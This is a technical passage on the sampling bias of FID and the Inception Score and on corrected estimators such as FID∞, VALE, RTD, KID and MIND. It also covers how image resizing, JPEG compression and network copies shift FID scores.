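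$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_n] = \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{n} + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_n$ is the score with $n$ images, $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited images, and $K$ is a constant that depends on both the generator and the reference.

For Gaussian features and a known reference, an expansion by Chen and colleagues shows what determines $K$:

$$K = \mathrm{Tr}(C_g) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i + \sum_{i<j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

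The $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of $(C_g^{1/2}C_rC_g^{1/2})^{1/2}$. For a perfect generator, these are the variances of the features along their main directions. The last sum runs over all pairs of directions and is usually by far the largest term.

Each fraction in that sum is smaller than the smaller of its two variances. A pair of directions that both have variance 1 contributes 0.5, while a pair with variances 1 and 0.01 contributes about 0.01. If a few directions contain most of the variation, nearly all pairs contribute very little, and the bias is much smaller than in the identity case.

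Fitting $K/n$ to the StyleGAN2 scores for the two larger face samples gives a $K$ of about 37,600. This implies a bias of about 0.75 at 50,000 images per side and a score of about 4.55 with unlimited images. For cats, the same calculation gives a bias of about 1.04. If the features had been uncorrelated with variances of 1, sampling both sides would have produced a bias of about 42.

The fit predicts 12.07 for faces at 5,000 images, but the measured value is 11.65, probably because the smaller terms matter in such small samples. Even large samples may not remove the bias completely. In some of Chen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the plug-in score was still noticeably above bias-corrected estimates at 300,000 images.

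Real photos show the same effect. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test photos of CIFAR-10, which should have almost the same distribution. With 10,000 images from each, the FID was still about 8.1 and was falling as the samples grew. KID was close to zero with far fewer images.

### Reversed rankings

If $K$ were the same for every generator, the bias would raise all scores equally and leave the ranking intact. Bińkowski and colleagues show with a single Gaussian feature that this isn't guaranteed. For $n$ generated images and a known reference, the expected score is exactly

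$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_n] = (m_r-m_g)^2 + \frac{n+1}{n}\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_r^2 - 2a_n\sigma_r\sigma_g$$

where $a_n$, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the fact that a sample standard deviation is a little too small on average. For 100 images it is 0.99748.

Let the real feature have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perfect generator has a true FID of 0, while a generator with a standard deviation of 0.99 has a true FID of 0.0001. With 100 images, their expected scores are:

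| Generator | True FID | Expected FID with 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 (perfect) | 0 | 0.01504 |
| Standard deviation 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01489 |

The worse generator gets the better expected score because its images vary less, so its sample mean and standard deviation have smaller errors. These smaller errors lower its expected score by more than the reduced variation raises it. At this sample size, a generator with a standard deviation of about 0.988 has the lowest expected score. In the earlier case with 2,048 uncorrelated features, the standard deviation that gives the lowest expected score is about 0.995 at 50,000 images and about 0.95 at 5,000.

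Small samples can therefore favour generators with too little variety, as they probably did in the 200-image tests in the previous section.

In the one-feature example, however, the averages differ by only 0.00015. Single evaluations have a standard deviation about a hundred times as large, so one comparison would give an almost random order. With many features, the bias can be much larger than the random variation. Chen and colleagues prove that, with $d$ features and $n$ images, the bias grows with $d^2/n$ in the worst case, while the standard deviation grows only with about $\sqrt{d/n}$ when there are many more images than features.

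Bińkowski and colleagues also constructed an example with 2,048 features. They drew Gaussian values and replaced the negative ones with zero, which they consider a reasonably good fit to Inception features. Distribution A had the wrong mean before this replacement. Distribution B had the right mean but the wrong covariance, and its features varied more. With the reference known exactly, the scores were:

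| Samples from A or B | FID of A | FID of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |
| 100,000 | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |
| 50,000 | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |

B is closer to the reference, but with 50,000 samples A scored better in all 100 evaluations. The bias was about 10.7 for A and 21.4 for B, and this gap was large enough to reverse the true difference of 8.2. The standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, so repeating the evaluation would have made the wrong ranking look more reliable. With 100,000 samples, the ranking was correct in all 100 evaluations.

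This example proves that a reversal can happen at the standard sample size, but it was constructed to produce one. The true scores differ by less than 1% and are hundreds of times higher than those of current generators.

Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against $1/n$ for several GANs and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes, which correspond to $K$. Most of the GANs had been trained on different datasets, so their scores weren't directly comparable. But two were separately trained copies of DCGAN, an early GAN design, with no other differences, and which one had the lower FID depended on the sample size.

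$K$ can differ between generators with the same architecture, as it does for these two copies. But their lines are close together near the point where they cross, so this example is better evidence about near ties than about generators of clearly different quality.

### Why FID has no unbiased estimator

A better formula might seem able to remove the bias, but Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no formula using a fixed number of images can do so for every distribution. Their proof mixes two distributions, $P_0$ and $P_1$. Each image comes from $P_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise from $P_0$. Take any estimator that uses $n$ images, and let $e_j$ be its average result when exactly $j$ of them come from $P_1$. Its overall average is

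$$\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}e_j$$

This is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n$, however the estimator uses the images. An unbiased estimator could exist only if the true FID were also such a polynomial.

It isn't, as a single feature shows. Let the reference and $P_0$ both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $P_1$ have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The mixture has variance $1+3\alpha$, so its FID is

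$$\big(\sqrt{1+3\alpha}-1\big)^2 = 2 + 3\alpha - 2\sqrt{1+3\alpha}$$

No polynomial equals this square root for all values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so no estimator can have the right average for every mixture. KID depends only on pairs of images, so its true value is a polynomial of degree 2 in $\alpha$, which an estimator's average can match.

The proof doesn't cover exactly Gaussian features, because a mixture of two different Gaussians isn't itself Gaussian, so an unbiased estimator might still exist for them. Bińkowski and colleagues consider this irrelevant in practice, since Inception features are clearly not Gaussian. The proof also doesn't rule out an estimator with a very small bias. Chong and Forsyth point out that a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate the square root as closely as one likes. Their own correction estimates the score at unlimited $n$ from scores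 at several sample sizes.

### Why the Inception Score comes out too low

The Inception Score has the opposite bias, so small samples lower it on average. Suppose a generator produces dogs and cats equally often and the classifier is always certain, so the true score is 2. A sample of two images will contain one of each half the time, for a score of 2. Otherwise both images show the same animal and the score is 1, so the average score is 1.5.

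The same thing happens with more images and classes. The logarithm of the score is $H(y) - H(y|x)$. The term $H(y|x)$ is an average over images, so it has no bias. The term $H(y)$ is the entropy of the average prediction. Entropy is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards, so random errors in the class shares lower it on average.

Suppose again that every prediction is certain, now with $c$ classes. The observed share of class $k$ then varies around its true share $p_k$ with variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n$. The entropy term $-p_k\ln p_k$ has second derivative $-1/p_k$, so the error lowers it on average by half the variance divided by $p_k$, which is $(1-p_k)/(2n)$. Summed over the classes, this gives

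$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \mathrm{IS}_n] \approx \ln \mathrm{IS}_\infty - \frac{c-1}{2n}$$

Chong and Forsyth derive the two-class version, including for uncertain predictions. With 1,000 classes and 5,000 images, the formula gives a reduction of 0.0999 in the natural log of the score. A generator with a perfect score of 1,000 would get about 905, or about 990 with all 50,000 images in one group. The usual averaging over ten groups of 5,000 doesn't help, because each group has the bias of a 5,000-image sample.

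Uncertain predictions vary less from image to image than certain ones, so the bias is smaller for ordinary generators. The loss is therefore approximately 0 to 10% with groups of 5,000 images, and 0 to 1% with 50,000 images scored together. If two generators are evaluated at the same sample size, their average scores can reverse their true ranking only if their true scores differ by no more than these percentages.

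This makes the bias a smaller problem for IS than the weaknesses described earlier. Chong and Forsyth measured an average IS of 93 for BigGAN with 5,000 images, so the true value should be at most about 103. The standard deviation between runs was 2.1.

The bias of IS also depends on how researchers choose the classes to generate. If a generator always produces the requested class and each group contains exactly five images of every class, the observed class shares have no random error. A perfect generator would then get the maximum IS of 1,000 even from 5,000 images. Picking classes at random adds random error to the shares, so two IS values from equally large samples may still have different biases.

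### When a fixed number of images is enough

The usual remedy is to compute every generator's score from the same number of images, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call crucial. In their table, the face generator scores 8.31 with 10,000 images and 5.30 with 50,000, a difference that could be mistaken for a large improvement. Chong and Forsyth note that published papers have used both sizes. But they argue that using the same number of images doesn't make comparisons fair, because each generator has its own $K$, and they advise never comparing generators by FID at any finite $n$.

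Which side is right depends on how far apart the generators are. For two generators, 1 and 2, the expected scores at the same $n$ are sure to have the right order if

$$\big|\mathrm{FID}_{\infty,1} - \mathrm{FID}_{\infty,2}\big| > \frac{|K_1-K_2|}{n}$$

When two generators are compared, only the difference between their values of $K$ matters. If a rival to the StyleGAN2 face generator had a $K$ 10% higher than 37,600, its disadvantage at 50,000 images would be about 0.075, which is negligible if the true scores are 4.5 and 6. At 5,000 images the disadvantage would be 0.75, which could reverse a gap that many papers would report as progress.

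Two evaluations from the previous sections suggest that $K$ can be almost the same for related generators. Yang and colleagues' FIDs for the six versions of pMF-H and JiT-H ranged from 0.72 to 2.29. Vashist and colleagues' FIDs for the same six versions, computed with 100,000 images, were 0.32 to 0.34 lower.

If the first evaluation used the conventional 50,000 images and the two teams' software gives matching scores, doubling the sample removed half of the bias. The bias at 50,000 images would then be about 0.65, nearly all of the best score of 0.72. It was about the same for all six models, so it hardly affected the comparison between them.

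Vashist and colleagues' two samples of 50,000 real training photos had FIDs of 0.76 and 0.85. These scores are almost entirely bias, because the samples' true distance from the training set is practically zero. On these figures, a perfect generator's bias would be 0.1 to 0.2 higher than that of the six models. A generator could therefore have a slightly lower FID than a perfect one without matching the real distribution better.

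The number of real images also matters. Chong and Forsyth treat the reference statistics as fixed because a proper comparison uses the same real photos for every generator. Errors in those statistics are then the same in every evaluation, but they can still affect two generators' scores differently. Some datasets have too few photos to reduce these errors much. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had only 4,678 real dog photos, so generating more images would have improved the statistics for the generated images but not for the real ones.

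A fixed $n$ is therefore good enough for ranking generators whose scores are far apart and for tracking a model whose variety changes little during training. It is much less reliable when the sample is small, the scores are close, or one generator's images are noticeably less varied. Chong and Forsyth's advice is too strict for the first group but suits the second, because there the bias can favour the generator with less variety.

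## Estimators that correct for sample size

Researchers can estimate the FID that each generator would get with unlimited images, instead of comparing generators at a fixed number of images. Chong and Forsyth proposed a simple method for this, FID∞, and later work has made it more accurate. Other researchers have replaced the Fréchet formula with distances that need fewer images. All these methods address only sampling error, so if a generator gets a low FID by reproducing seat belts and bow ties accurately, a better estimate of its FID will still be low.

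### Extrapolating to unlimited images

The bias of the plug-in estimator is roughly $K/n$, so a plot of FID against $1/n$ is almost a straight line. Unlimited images correspond to $1/n = 0$, and FID∞ is the height of the line at that point. Chong and Forsyth compute it as follows:

1. Generate 50,000 images and extract their Inception features.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000.
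3. For each size, shuffle the features, take that many, and compute the ordinary FID against a fixed reference set.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores as a function of $1/n$ and read off its value at zero.

This takes no more images than an ordinary evaluation, because all the subsets come from the same pool. Chong and Forsyth found that spacing the subset sizes evenly in $1/n$ made the extrapolation worse. Most of the sizes are then small, and smaller subsets give noisier scores.

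Two sample sizes are enough to see how the correction works. Split $N$ images into groups of $N/3$ and $2N/3$. If the bias is exactly $K/n$, then

$$2\,\mathrm{FID}_{2N/3} - \mathrm{FID}_{N/3} = 2\Big(\mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{3K}{2N}\Big) - \Big(\mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{3K}{N}\Big) = \mathrm{FID}_\infty$$

$K$ cancels, so its value isn't needed. The StyleGAN2 face generator from the previous section scored 11.65 with 5,000 images and 8.31 with 10,000, which gives $2 \times 8.31 - 11.65 = 4.97$. This is 0.42 above the estimate of 4.55 from the line through its scores at 10,000 and 50,000 images, while the 10,000-image score alone is 3.76 above that estimate.

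Extrapolation amplifies random variation. For Gaussian features, formulas by Chen and colleagues imply that the two-point version with separate groups has about three times the standard deviation of the plug-in estimator. With 15 overlapping subsets from one pool, the standard deviation is about 16% higher than the plug-in's.

Chong and Forsyth tested the extrapolation to infinite sample size by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000 and then measuring it, since nobody can generate unlimited images to check it directly. The predictions were accurate for all the GANs they tested. This is good evidence that FID is linear in 1/N, where N is the number of images, but doubling the sample removes only half of the remaining bias, so the extrapolation over the other half remains untested.

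### Evenly spaced noise and IS∞

A GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image. Independent random lists leave clusters and gaps in the space of possible inputs, so some kinds of image appear too often in a sample and others too rarely. Chong and Forsyth replaced the random lists with a Sobol sequence, whose points fill the space more evenly. Their program converts each coordinate, a number between 0 and 1, to the corresponding value from a normal distribution. It also scrambles the sequence's digits so that repeated evaluations use different images.

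The table shows the standard deviation of FID over 50 evaluations with 50,000 images each.

| Generator | Average FID | Random inputs | Sobol inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 14.6 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| ProGAN | 9.9 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| StyleGAN | 4.3 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 9.9 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| BigGAN, CIFAR-10 | 8.3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

Only the reductions for DCGAN and the ImageNet BigGAN are larger than chance would usually produce with 50 runs. The average scores changed by at most 0.03, so Sobol sampling makes FID slightly less noisy but hardly reduces its bias. The advantage of Sobol sampling also tends to shrink as the number of inputs grows, which matters for diffusion models because they often start from thousands of random numbers. Chen and colleagues did not use Sobol sampling when they tested FID∞ on recent generators.

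The same extrapolation works for the Inception Score and gives IS∞. Small samples lower IS, so the line slopes in the opposite direction from FID's. IS is also noisier. For the ImageNet BigGAN with 5,000 images, Sobol inputs reduced the standard deviation from 2.1 to 1.6. Predictions of its IS at 100,000 images were again accurate. But with 50,000 images scored together, the bias of IS is at most about 1%, so IS∞ has little to correct.

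### Higher-order corrections

Fitting a straight line can't remove the smaller bias terms, which shrink as $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and so on. Chen and colleagues worked out how much these terms matter and proposed two estimators that reduce them further: variance-aware linear extrapolation (VALE) and Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD).

Their theory assumes that both sets of features are exactly Gaussian, that the reference mean and covariance are known, and that no direction has a variance above a fixed limit. For $d$ features and $n$ images, the worst-case errors are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

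| Estimator | Random error | Bias | Images needed grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d^2/n$ | $d^2$ |
| FID∞ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d^3/n^2$ | $d^{3/2}$ |
| VALE, order 2 | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d^4/n^3$ | $d^{4/3}$ |
| RTD | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | negligible | $d$ |

For 2,048 features, the entries in the last column are about 4.2 million, 93,000, 26,000 and 2,048. These numbers show how differently the methods scale, but they omit constant factors and so aren't recommended sample sizes. Chen and colleagues also prove that no estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, so RTD is optimal up to a constant factor.

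VALE fits a curve where FID∞ fits a line. At order 2, the curve is

$$\mathrm{FID}_n \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{a_1}{n} + \frac{a_2}{n^2}$$

It also gives more weight to scores from larger subsets, because those scores are less noisy. On Inception features, this weighting reduced the typical error by 26%, averaged over orders 1 to 3, and a better choice of subset sizes reduced it by another 11%. Higher orders remove more bias but amplify the noise, and in tests of the unweighted version, the error rose sharply beyond order 4.

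RTD removes the cause of the bias rather than extrapolating. The bias arises because the FID formula in effect squares random errors. Suppose you want to know $\mu^2$ but can only measure $\mu$ with some noise. Squaring one measurement overestimates $\mu^2$ on average, by the variance of the noise. You can avoid this by multiplying two independent measurements, whose product is right on average because their errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign.

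To apply this to FID, RTD first uses some of the images to make a rough "pilot" estimate of the covariance. It then writes the covariance part of FID as a power series in the relative difference between the true covariance and the pilot. For the squared term, it splits the remaining images into two groups and combines their separate estimates. For the cubed term, it uses three groups. It stops once further terms should be negligible. Chen and colleagues found this strategy in conversations with the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro.

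They also tried the corrections in the simulation from the previous section, where the plug-in estimates averaged 37.86 for a true distance of 5. FID∞ averaged −9.13, which is impossible for a squared distance. Fitting a quadratic curve gave 6.92, a cubic gave 4.75, and RTD gave 4.90. FID∞ probably overcorrected so much because its smallest subset had 5,000 samples, the same as the number of features, so the terms that FID∞ ignores were large. The simulation also gave all features the same variance, which makes the bias unusually large.

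Inception features aren't Gaussian, so neither the error rates nor the proof that RTD is optimal applies to them directly. Chong and Forsyth's argument for a leading bias of $K/n$ doesn't depend on Gaussian features, which gives extrapolation some justification in practice. Experiments are needed to determine how well the corrections work on real images.

### A test on seven ImageNet generators

Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images with each of seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which build an image piece by piece). For each generator, they used 300,000 images to compute a reference value and split the rest into five test blocks of 50,000. The table gives the median absolute error over the five blocks, averaged over the seven generators.

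| Images | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE, order 2 | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.144 | 0.108 | 0.149 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

With 50,000 images, FID∞ has about a fifth of the plug-in estimator's error, and RTD has about an eighth. Second-order VALE with 10,000 images matches the accuracy of FID∞ with 50,000. All the calculations for 50,000 images took two seconds or less, so the main benefit is having to generate fewer images.

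RTD fails at 10,000 images because its pilot is too rough, using only about 6,000 images for 2,048 features. If the features were Gaussian, a standard result on random matrices implies that the true variance in some directions would be up to 5.8 times the pilot's estimate, a relative difference of 4.8. Powers of 4.8 grow, so cutting the series short leaves a very large error. With 50,000 images, the largest relative difference is about 0.83, and the series converges. With CLIP's 768 features, RTD's error at 10,000 images was only 0.13.

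The true FIDs of these generators are unknown, so the errors in the table are differences from an RTD estimate based on the 300,000 reference images. RTD still had the lowest error at 50,000 images when the reference was FID∞ on the same 300,000 images, so its lead there does not depend on using an RTD estimate as the reference. The two references differed by only 0.010 on average.

The size of RTD's lead over VALE is less certain. When Chen and colleagues drew random samples of 50,000 from the reference images, the typical error was only 0.037 for FID∞ and 0.025 for second-order VALE. Those samples overlap with the reference, but too little to explain a fourfold difference in error. The test blocks therefore seem to differ systematically from the reference images by roughly 0.1, which is more than the gap between RTD and VALE. VALE's settings were also tuned on the same seven generators,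 so it might do somewhat worse on others.

The plug-in's error varied little across the seven generators, with a standard deviation of 0.027 at 50,000 images and 0.134 at 10,000. Since most of the error is bias, these generators must have similar values of $K$, despite their different designs. A correction should therefore lower their scores by similar amounts and rarely change their order.

The table below compares their published FIDs with the estimates from 300,000 images. The last column applies RTD to DINOv2 features.

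| Image size | Generator | Published FID | RTD estimate of FID | RTD estimate of FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 px | StyleGAN-XL | 1.51 | 1.94 | 207 |
| 64 px | DDO/EDM2-S | 0.97 | 0.33 | 63 |
| 256 px | StyleGAN-XL | 2.30 | 1.58 | 202 |
| 256 px | VAR-d30 | 1.73 | 1.13 | 65 |
| 512 px | StyleGAN-XL | 2.41 | 1.75 | 211 |
| 512 px | DDO/EDM2-L | 1.21 | 0.64 | 40 |
| 512 px | VAR-d36 | 2.63 | 1.96 | 53 |

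Six of the seven estimates are 0.57 to 0.72 below the published scores, and the ranking at each image size is the same. The estimate for StyleGAN-XL at 64 pixels is higher than its published score. Sampling bias can't explain an increase, so the two scores probably come from different evaluation set-ups.

At 512 pixels, StyleGAN-XL still has a lower FID than VAR-d36 after the correction, but its DINOv2 distance is four times as high. Inception and DINOv2 features rank the two generators differently, and a more accurate estimate of FID can't show which ranking is right.

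### Why KID needs no correction

KID has no sampling bias to begin with. Bińkowski and colleagues estimate it from $m$ generated images with features $x_i$ and $n$ real ones with features $y_j$:

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

Each term in the first sum compares two independently generated images, so its expected value is exactly the average similarity in KID's definition. The same holds for the other two sums, so the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. Including pairs with $i = j$ would also compare each image with itself. Such pairs are more similar than average, so they would raise the estimate by an amount proportional to one over the sample size.

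An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one evaluation, and it can even be negative. Bińkowski and colleagues scored several GANs trained on bedroom photos, including these two:

| Kernel used in training | FID (standard deviation) | KID (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational quadratic | 31.95 (0.28) | 0.028 (0.002) |
| Distance | 35.28 (0.21) | 0.032 (0.001) |

FID's standard deviation is less than 1% of its score, while KID's is about 3% to 7%. The FIDs are more than ten standard deviations apart, but the KIDs are only two to four apart. Chong and Forsyth suggest that few researchers adopted KID because of its relatively high variance.

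The comparison exaggerates KID's disadvantage, though, because each FID used 25,000 generated images, while the KID standard deviations seem to describe single subsets of 1,000. The reported KID is an average over 100 subsets, and that average could be up to about five times as precise as the KID from a single subset.

Bińkowski and colleagues recommend small subsets because KID compares every pair of images. With 50,000 generated and 50,000 real images, this requires about 5 billion comparisons. Splitting the images into subsets saves time but skips comparisons between images in different subsets, so the estimate is noisier than it could be.

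The variance of KID is easy to estimate, and its errors roughly follow a normal distribution for large samples, so researchers can test whether one generator is significantly closer to the real images than another. Bińkowski and colleagues used such a test during training, and halved the learning rate whenever the generator had failed three times in a row to improve significantly. A small standard deviation for FID doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because bias may shift every evaluation by almost the same amount.

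### MIND: averaging one-dimensional distances

Berthet and colleagues propose another approach, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND). Most of FID's bias comes from errors in estimating the covariance matrix. MIND compares the features along one direction at a time, so it doesn't estimate that matrix.

The program picks a random direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space and projects every image onto it, which reduces each image to a single number. It sorts the real numbers and the generated ones, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and averages the squared gaps. In one dimension this pairing is always the best possible. The program repeats the process for $M$ directions, usually 100 to 1,000, and averages the results:

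$$\mathrm{MIND} = \frac{3d}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(x_{i,j}-y_{i,j}\big)^2$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ and $y_{i,j}$ are the $j$-th smallest real and generated values along direction $i$, and $d$ is 2,048. Berthet and colleagues chose the factor $3d$ to make MIND values similar to FIDs on 64-pixel ImageNet photos, but the two scales aren't interchangeable. If the generated features differed from the real ones only by a shift of the mean, MIND would be three times the FID.

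They tested MIND with a diffusion model trained on those photos. One test measured how often two samples of real photos got a worse score than a real and a generated sample, which should never happen. MIND reliably separated real from generated images with 5,000 images per sample, while FID needed more than 10,000. In another test, the metrics were used to rank real photos by how strongly they had been blurred, covered with faint squares or mixed with celebrity portraits. With at least 5,000 images, FID did worse than MIND on all three kinds of damage.

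A maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel matched MIND on the damaged photos. Both that metric and "sliced FID", which averages the one-feature FID formula over random directions, did about as well as MIND at ordering five training snapshots. So the smaller sample requirement seems to come mainly from avoiding the full covariance matrix, and less from the sorting.

Sorting helps detect differences that a mean and a covariance miss. The pixel attack that cut FID to 11.2% of its original value cut sliced FID to 4.2%. MIND was less affected, but still fell to 31.1%.

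MIND has some sampling bias too, because two finite samples of real photos never match exactly when sorted. Its scores are therefore comparable only at the same sample size. Computing MIND with 5,000 images is more than a hundred times faster than computing FID and takes about a tenth of the memory, but generating the images usually takes far longer than computing either metric.

Berthet and colleagues compare against the plug-in FID, which is easy to beat at 5,000 images. A more useful test would compare MIND with second-order VALE on the same 10,000 images and count how often each correctly ranks generators of similar quality.

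## Resizing, compression and copies of the network

A generator's FID also depends on the program that computes it. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, 2021) raised one face generator's FID from 2.98 to 7.45 by changing only the software library used to shrink its images. The file format, the copy of Inception-v3 and the choice of reference photos can also change the score. Unlike sampling error, these shifts don't shrink as the number of images grows.

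### False patterns in shrunken images

A portrait 1,024 pixels wide has to shrink by a factor of 3.4 to fit Inception-v3's input of 299 pixels. The crudest method keeps only every third or fourth pixel. Suppose a program uses it to shrink an image by a factor of three, and the image consists of stripes one pixel wide, alternately white (1) and black (0). The remaining pixels are 1, 0, 1, 0, so the small image also has sharp stripes, but each now stands for three pixels of the original. The original would look grey from a distance, so these broad stripes are false, an error called aliasing.

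To prevent it, a program has to blur the image before picking pixels. The common bilinear filter takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, with weights proportional to

$$u(s) = \max(1-|s|,\,0)$$

where $s$ is the distance from the centre of the new pixel. If the program measures $s$ in new pixels, the filter gets wider as the image shrinks more. For a factor of three, the weights are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the stripes become 0.56, 0.44, 0.56, 0.44, which is almost uniform grey. If the program measures $s$ in old pixels, every neighbour is at least 1 away and gets a weight of zero. The "bilinear" filter then just keeps every third pixel.

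Parmar and colleagues found that the image library PIL widens its filters correctly when shrinking images, but the resizing functions in the usual TensorFlow and PyTorch programs for FID do not. OpenCV has the same fault. TensorFlow 2 has an option to fix it, which is off by default. In portraits shrunk with the faulty functions, hair and glasses looked noisy. In the worst case, someone can hide a completely different picture in a large image so that it appears only when the image is shrunk with a faulty function.

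Many generators make images of 256 pixels or less, which a program has to enlarge for Inception-v3, so aliasing isn't a problem at this step. But programs align the corners of an image in several ways, with different results, according to the documentation of torch-fidelity, a PyTorch library for IS, FID and KID. The effect is stronger for large enlargements, such as CIFAR-10's from 32 to 299 pixels.

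### Why a mismatch matters more than the method

Parmar and colleagues tested five resizing functions on FFHQ photos and StyleGAN2 faces, all 1,024 pixels wide. For the first two columns of the table, they resized the reference photos with PIL's bicubic filter and the images under test with the function listed on the left. For the last column, they resized both sets with the listed function.

| Resizing function | FID, same real photos | FID, StyleGAN2, mismatched | FID, StyleGAN2, matched |
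|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Keep nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

With matched resizing, all five scores lie within 0.31 of each other, but a mismatch adds up to 7.69. To see why, suppose for simplicity that a processing step adds the same list of numbers $\delta$ to every image's features. If it does this to both sets, $\delta$ cancels when the formula subtracts the means. If it affects only the generated images, the mean part of FID becomes

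$$\|m_r - m_g - \delta\|^2 = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \|\delta\|^2 - 2\,(m_r - m_g)\cdot\delta$$

The first term is the generator's own error and the second is the error from processing. The last term depends on whether the two errors point in related directions. It seems to be small on these faces, because the two errors sum to $2.98 + 4.34 = 7.32$, close to the measured 7.45. Real processing also changes the covariance, so this is only a rough account.

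A mismatch can easily occur by accident when one group publishes the mean and covariance of a dataset's features and another group processes its generated images with a different library. Using KID does not avoid the problem, since it rose tenfold under the TensorFlow mismatch, from 0.00051 to 0.00512.

The choice of resizing method still affects FID somewhat when real and generated images are resized the same way. On MetFaces, a dataset of faces from artworks, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 65.32 with PIL's bicubic filter and 57.45 with TensorFlow's bilinear one. The faulty functions tend to give lower scores. Parmar and colleagues think this is because they destroy detail that would reveal differences between the two sets, so a lower FID is no reason to prefer these functions.

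Researchers also resize photos before training, for example to make a 256-pixel version of FFHQ. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 three times on each of the differently resized versions and used PIL for every evaluation. The average FID was 6.21 for training photos resized with PIL's bicubic filter and 5.13 for those resized with PyTorch's bilinear filter. They suggest that properly resized photos contain more detail, which makes them harder to imitate. Rescoring can't remove this difference, because the generators were trained on different images. Two papers that both report results on "FFHQ at 256 pixels" may therefore have used training sets of unequal difficulty.

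### Rounding and JPEG compression

A generator outputs colour values with many decimals, while ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding to whole numbers changes FID by less than 0.01 but affects some other metrics far more. For example, perceptual path length measures how much an image changes when the generator's input changes by a tiny step, and divides that change by the square of the step. In torch-fidelity's tests with the smallest step, rounding raised perceptual path length from 31 to 1,147.

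JPEG compression has a much larger effect on FID than rounding. JPEG stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness and cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for fine patterns. A quality setting controls how much information is lost, and even the highest setting of 100 loses some.

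Parmar and colleagues compared 256-pixel FFHQ photos with JPEG copies of the same photos. At quality 75, PIL's default, the copies looked almost the same as the originals but had an FID of about 21. StyleGAN2's generated faces scored about 3, which means FID placed them closer to the original dataset than the compressed photos. The effect was weaker for 512-pixel photos, because shrinking them for Inception-v3 removes some of the compression artefacts.

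Compressing StyleGAN2's faces always worsened their FID, because the FFHQ photos were not compressed. For its church images, compression improved the FID, because the LSUN Church photos had been saved as JPEGs at quality 75 and StyleGAN2 only partly reproduced the compression artifacts. The church images had an FID of 4.00 when saved as lossless PNGs and 3.48 when saved as JPEGs at quality 87.

That is a 13% improvement without any change to the generator. It corresponds to the last term in the formula above, which shrinks when processing moves the generated images towards the reference. The term also explains why 87 worked better than 75. Suppose one feature measures compression artefacts and averages 1 in the real photos and 0.6 in the generated ones, which adds 0.16 to FID. Light compression that raises the generated average by 0.4 removes this penalty, but stronger compression that raises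 it by 1, to 1.6, increases the penalty to 0.36.

### The clean-fid procedure

Parmar and colleagues put their recommendations into a software library, clean-fid. An evaluation that follows them has four steps:

1. Save the images as PNG files, including the training photos when building a new dataset.
2. Resize real and generated images to 299 pixels with PIL's bicubic filter.
3. Extract Inception features and apply the ordinary FID formula.
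4. Compare with the library's precomputed reference statistics or, for a new dataset, compute them with the same library.

Choosing a "bicubic" filter in another library does not replace the second step. Clean-FID's project page, *FID calculation in PyTorch with proper image resizing and quantization steps*, reports an FID of at least 6 between FFHQ photos resized with the bicubic filters of OpenCV, PyTorch or TensorFlow and the same photos resized with PIL, which is worse than the 4.3 for the faulty bilinear filters.

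A Clean-FID score isn't comparable with an older score computed with different resizing, so Clean-FID also has two legacy modes that reproduce the scores of the old TensorFlow and PyTorch programs.

### Two copies of Inception-v3

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same StyleGAN2 generators with two copies of the network. Each score is an average over ten evaluations, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05.

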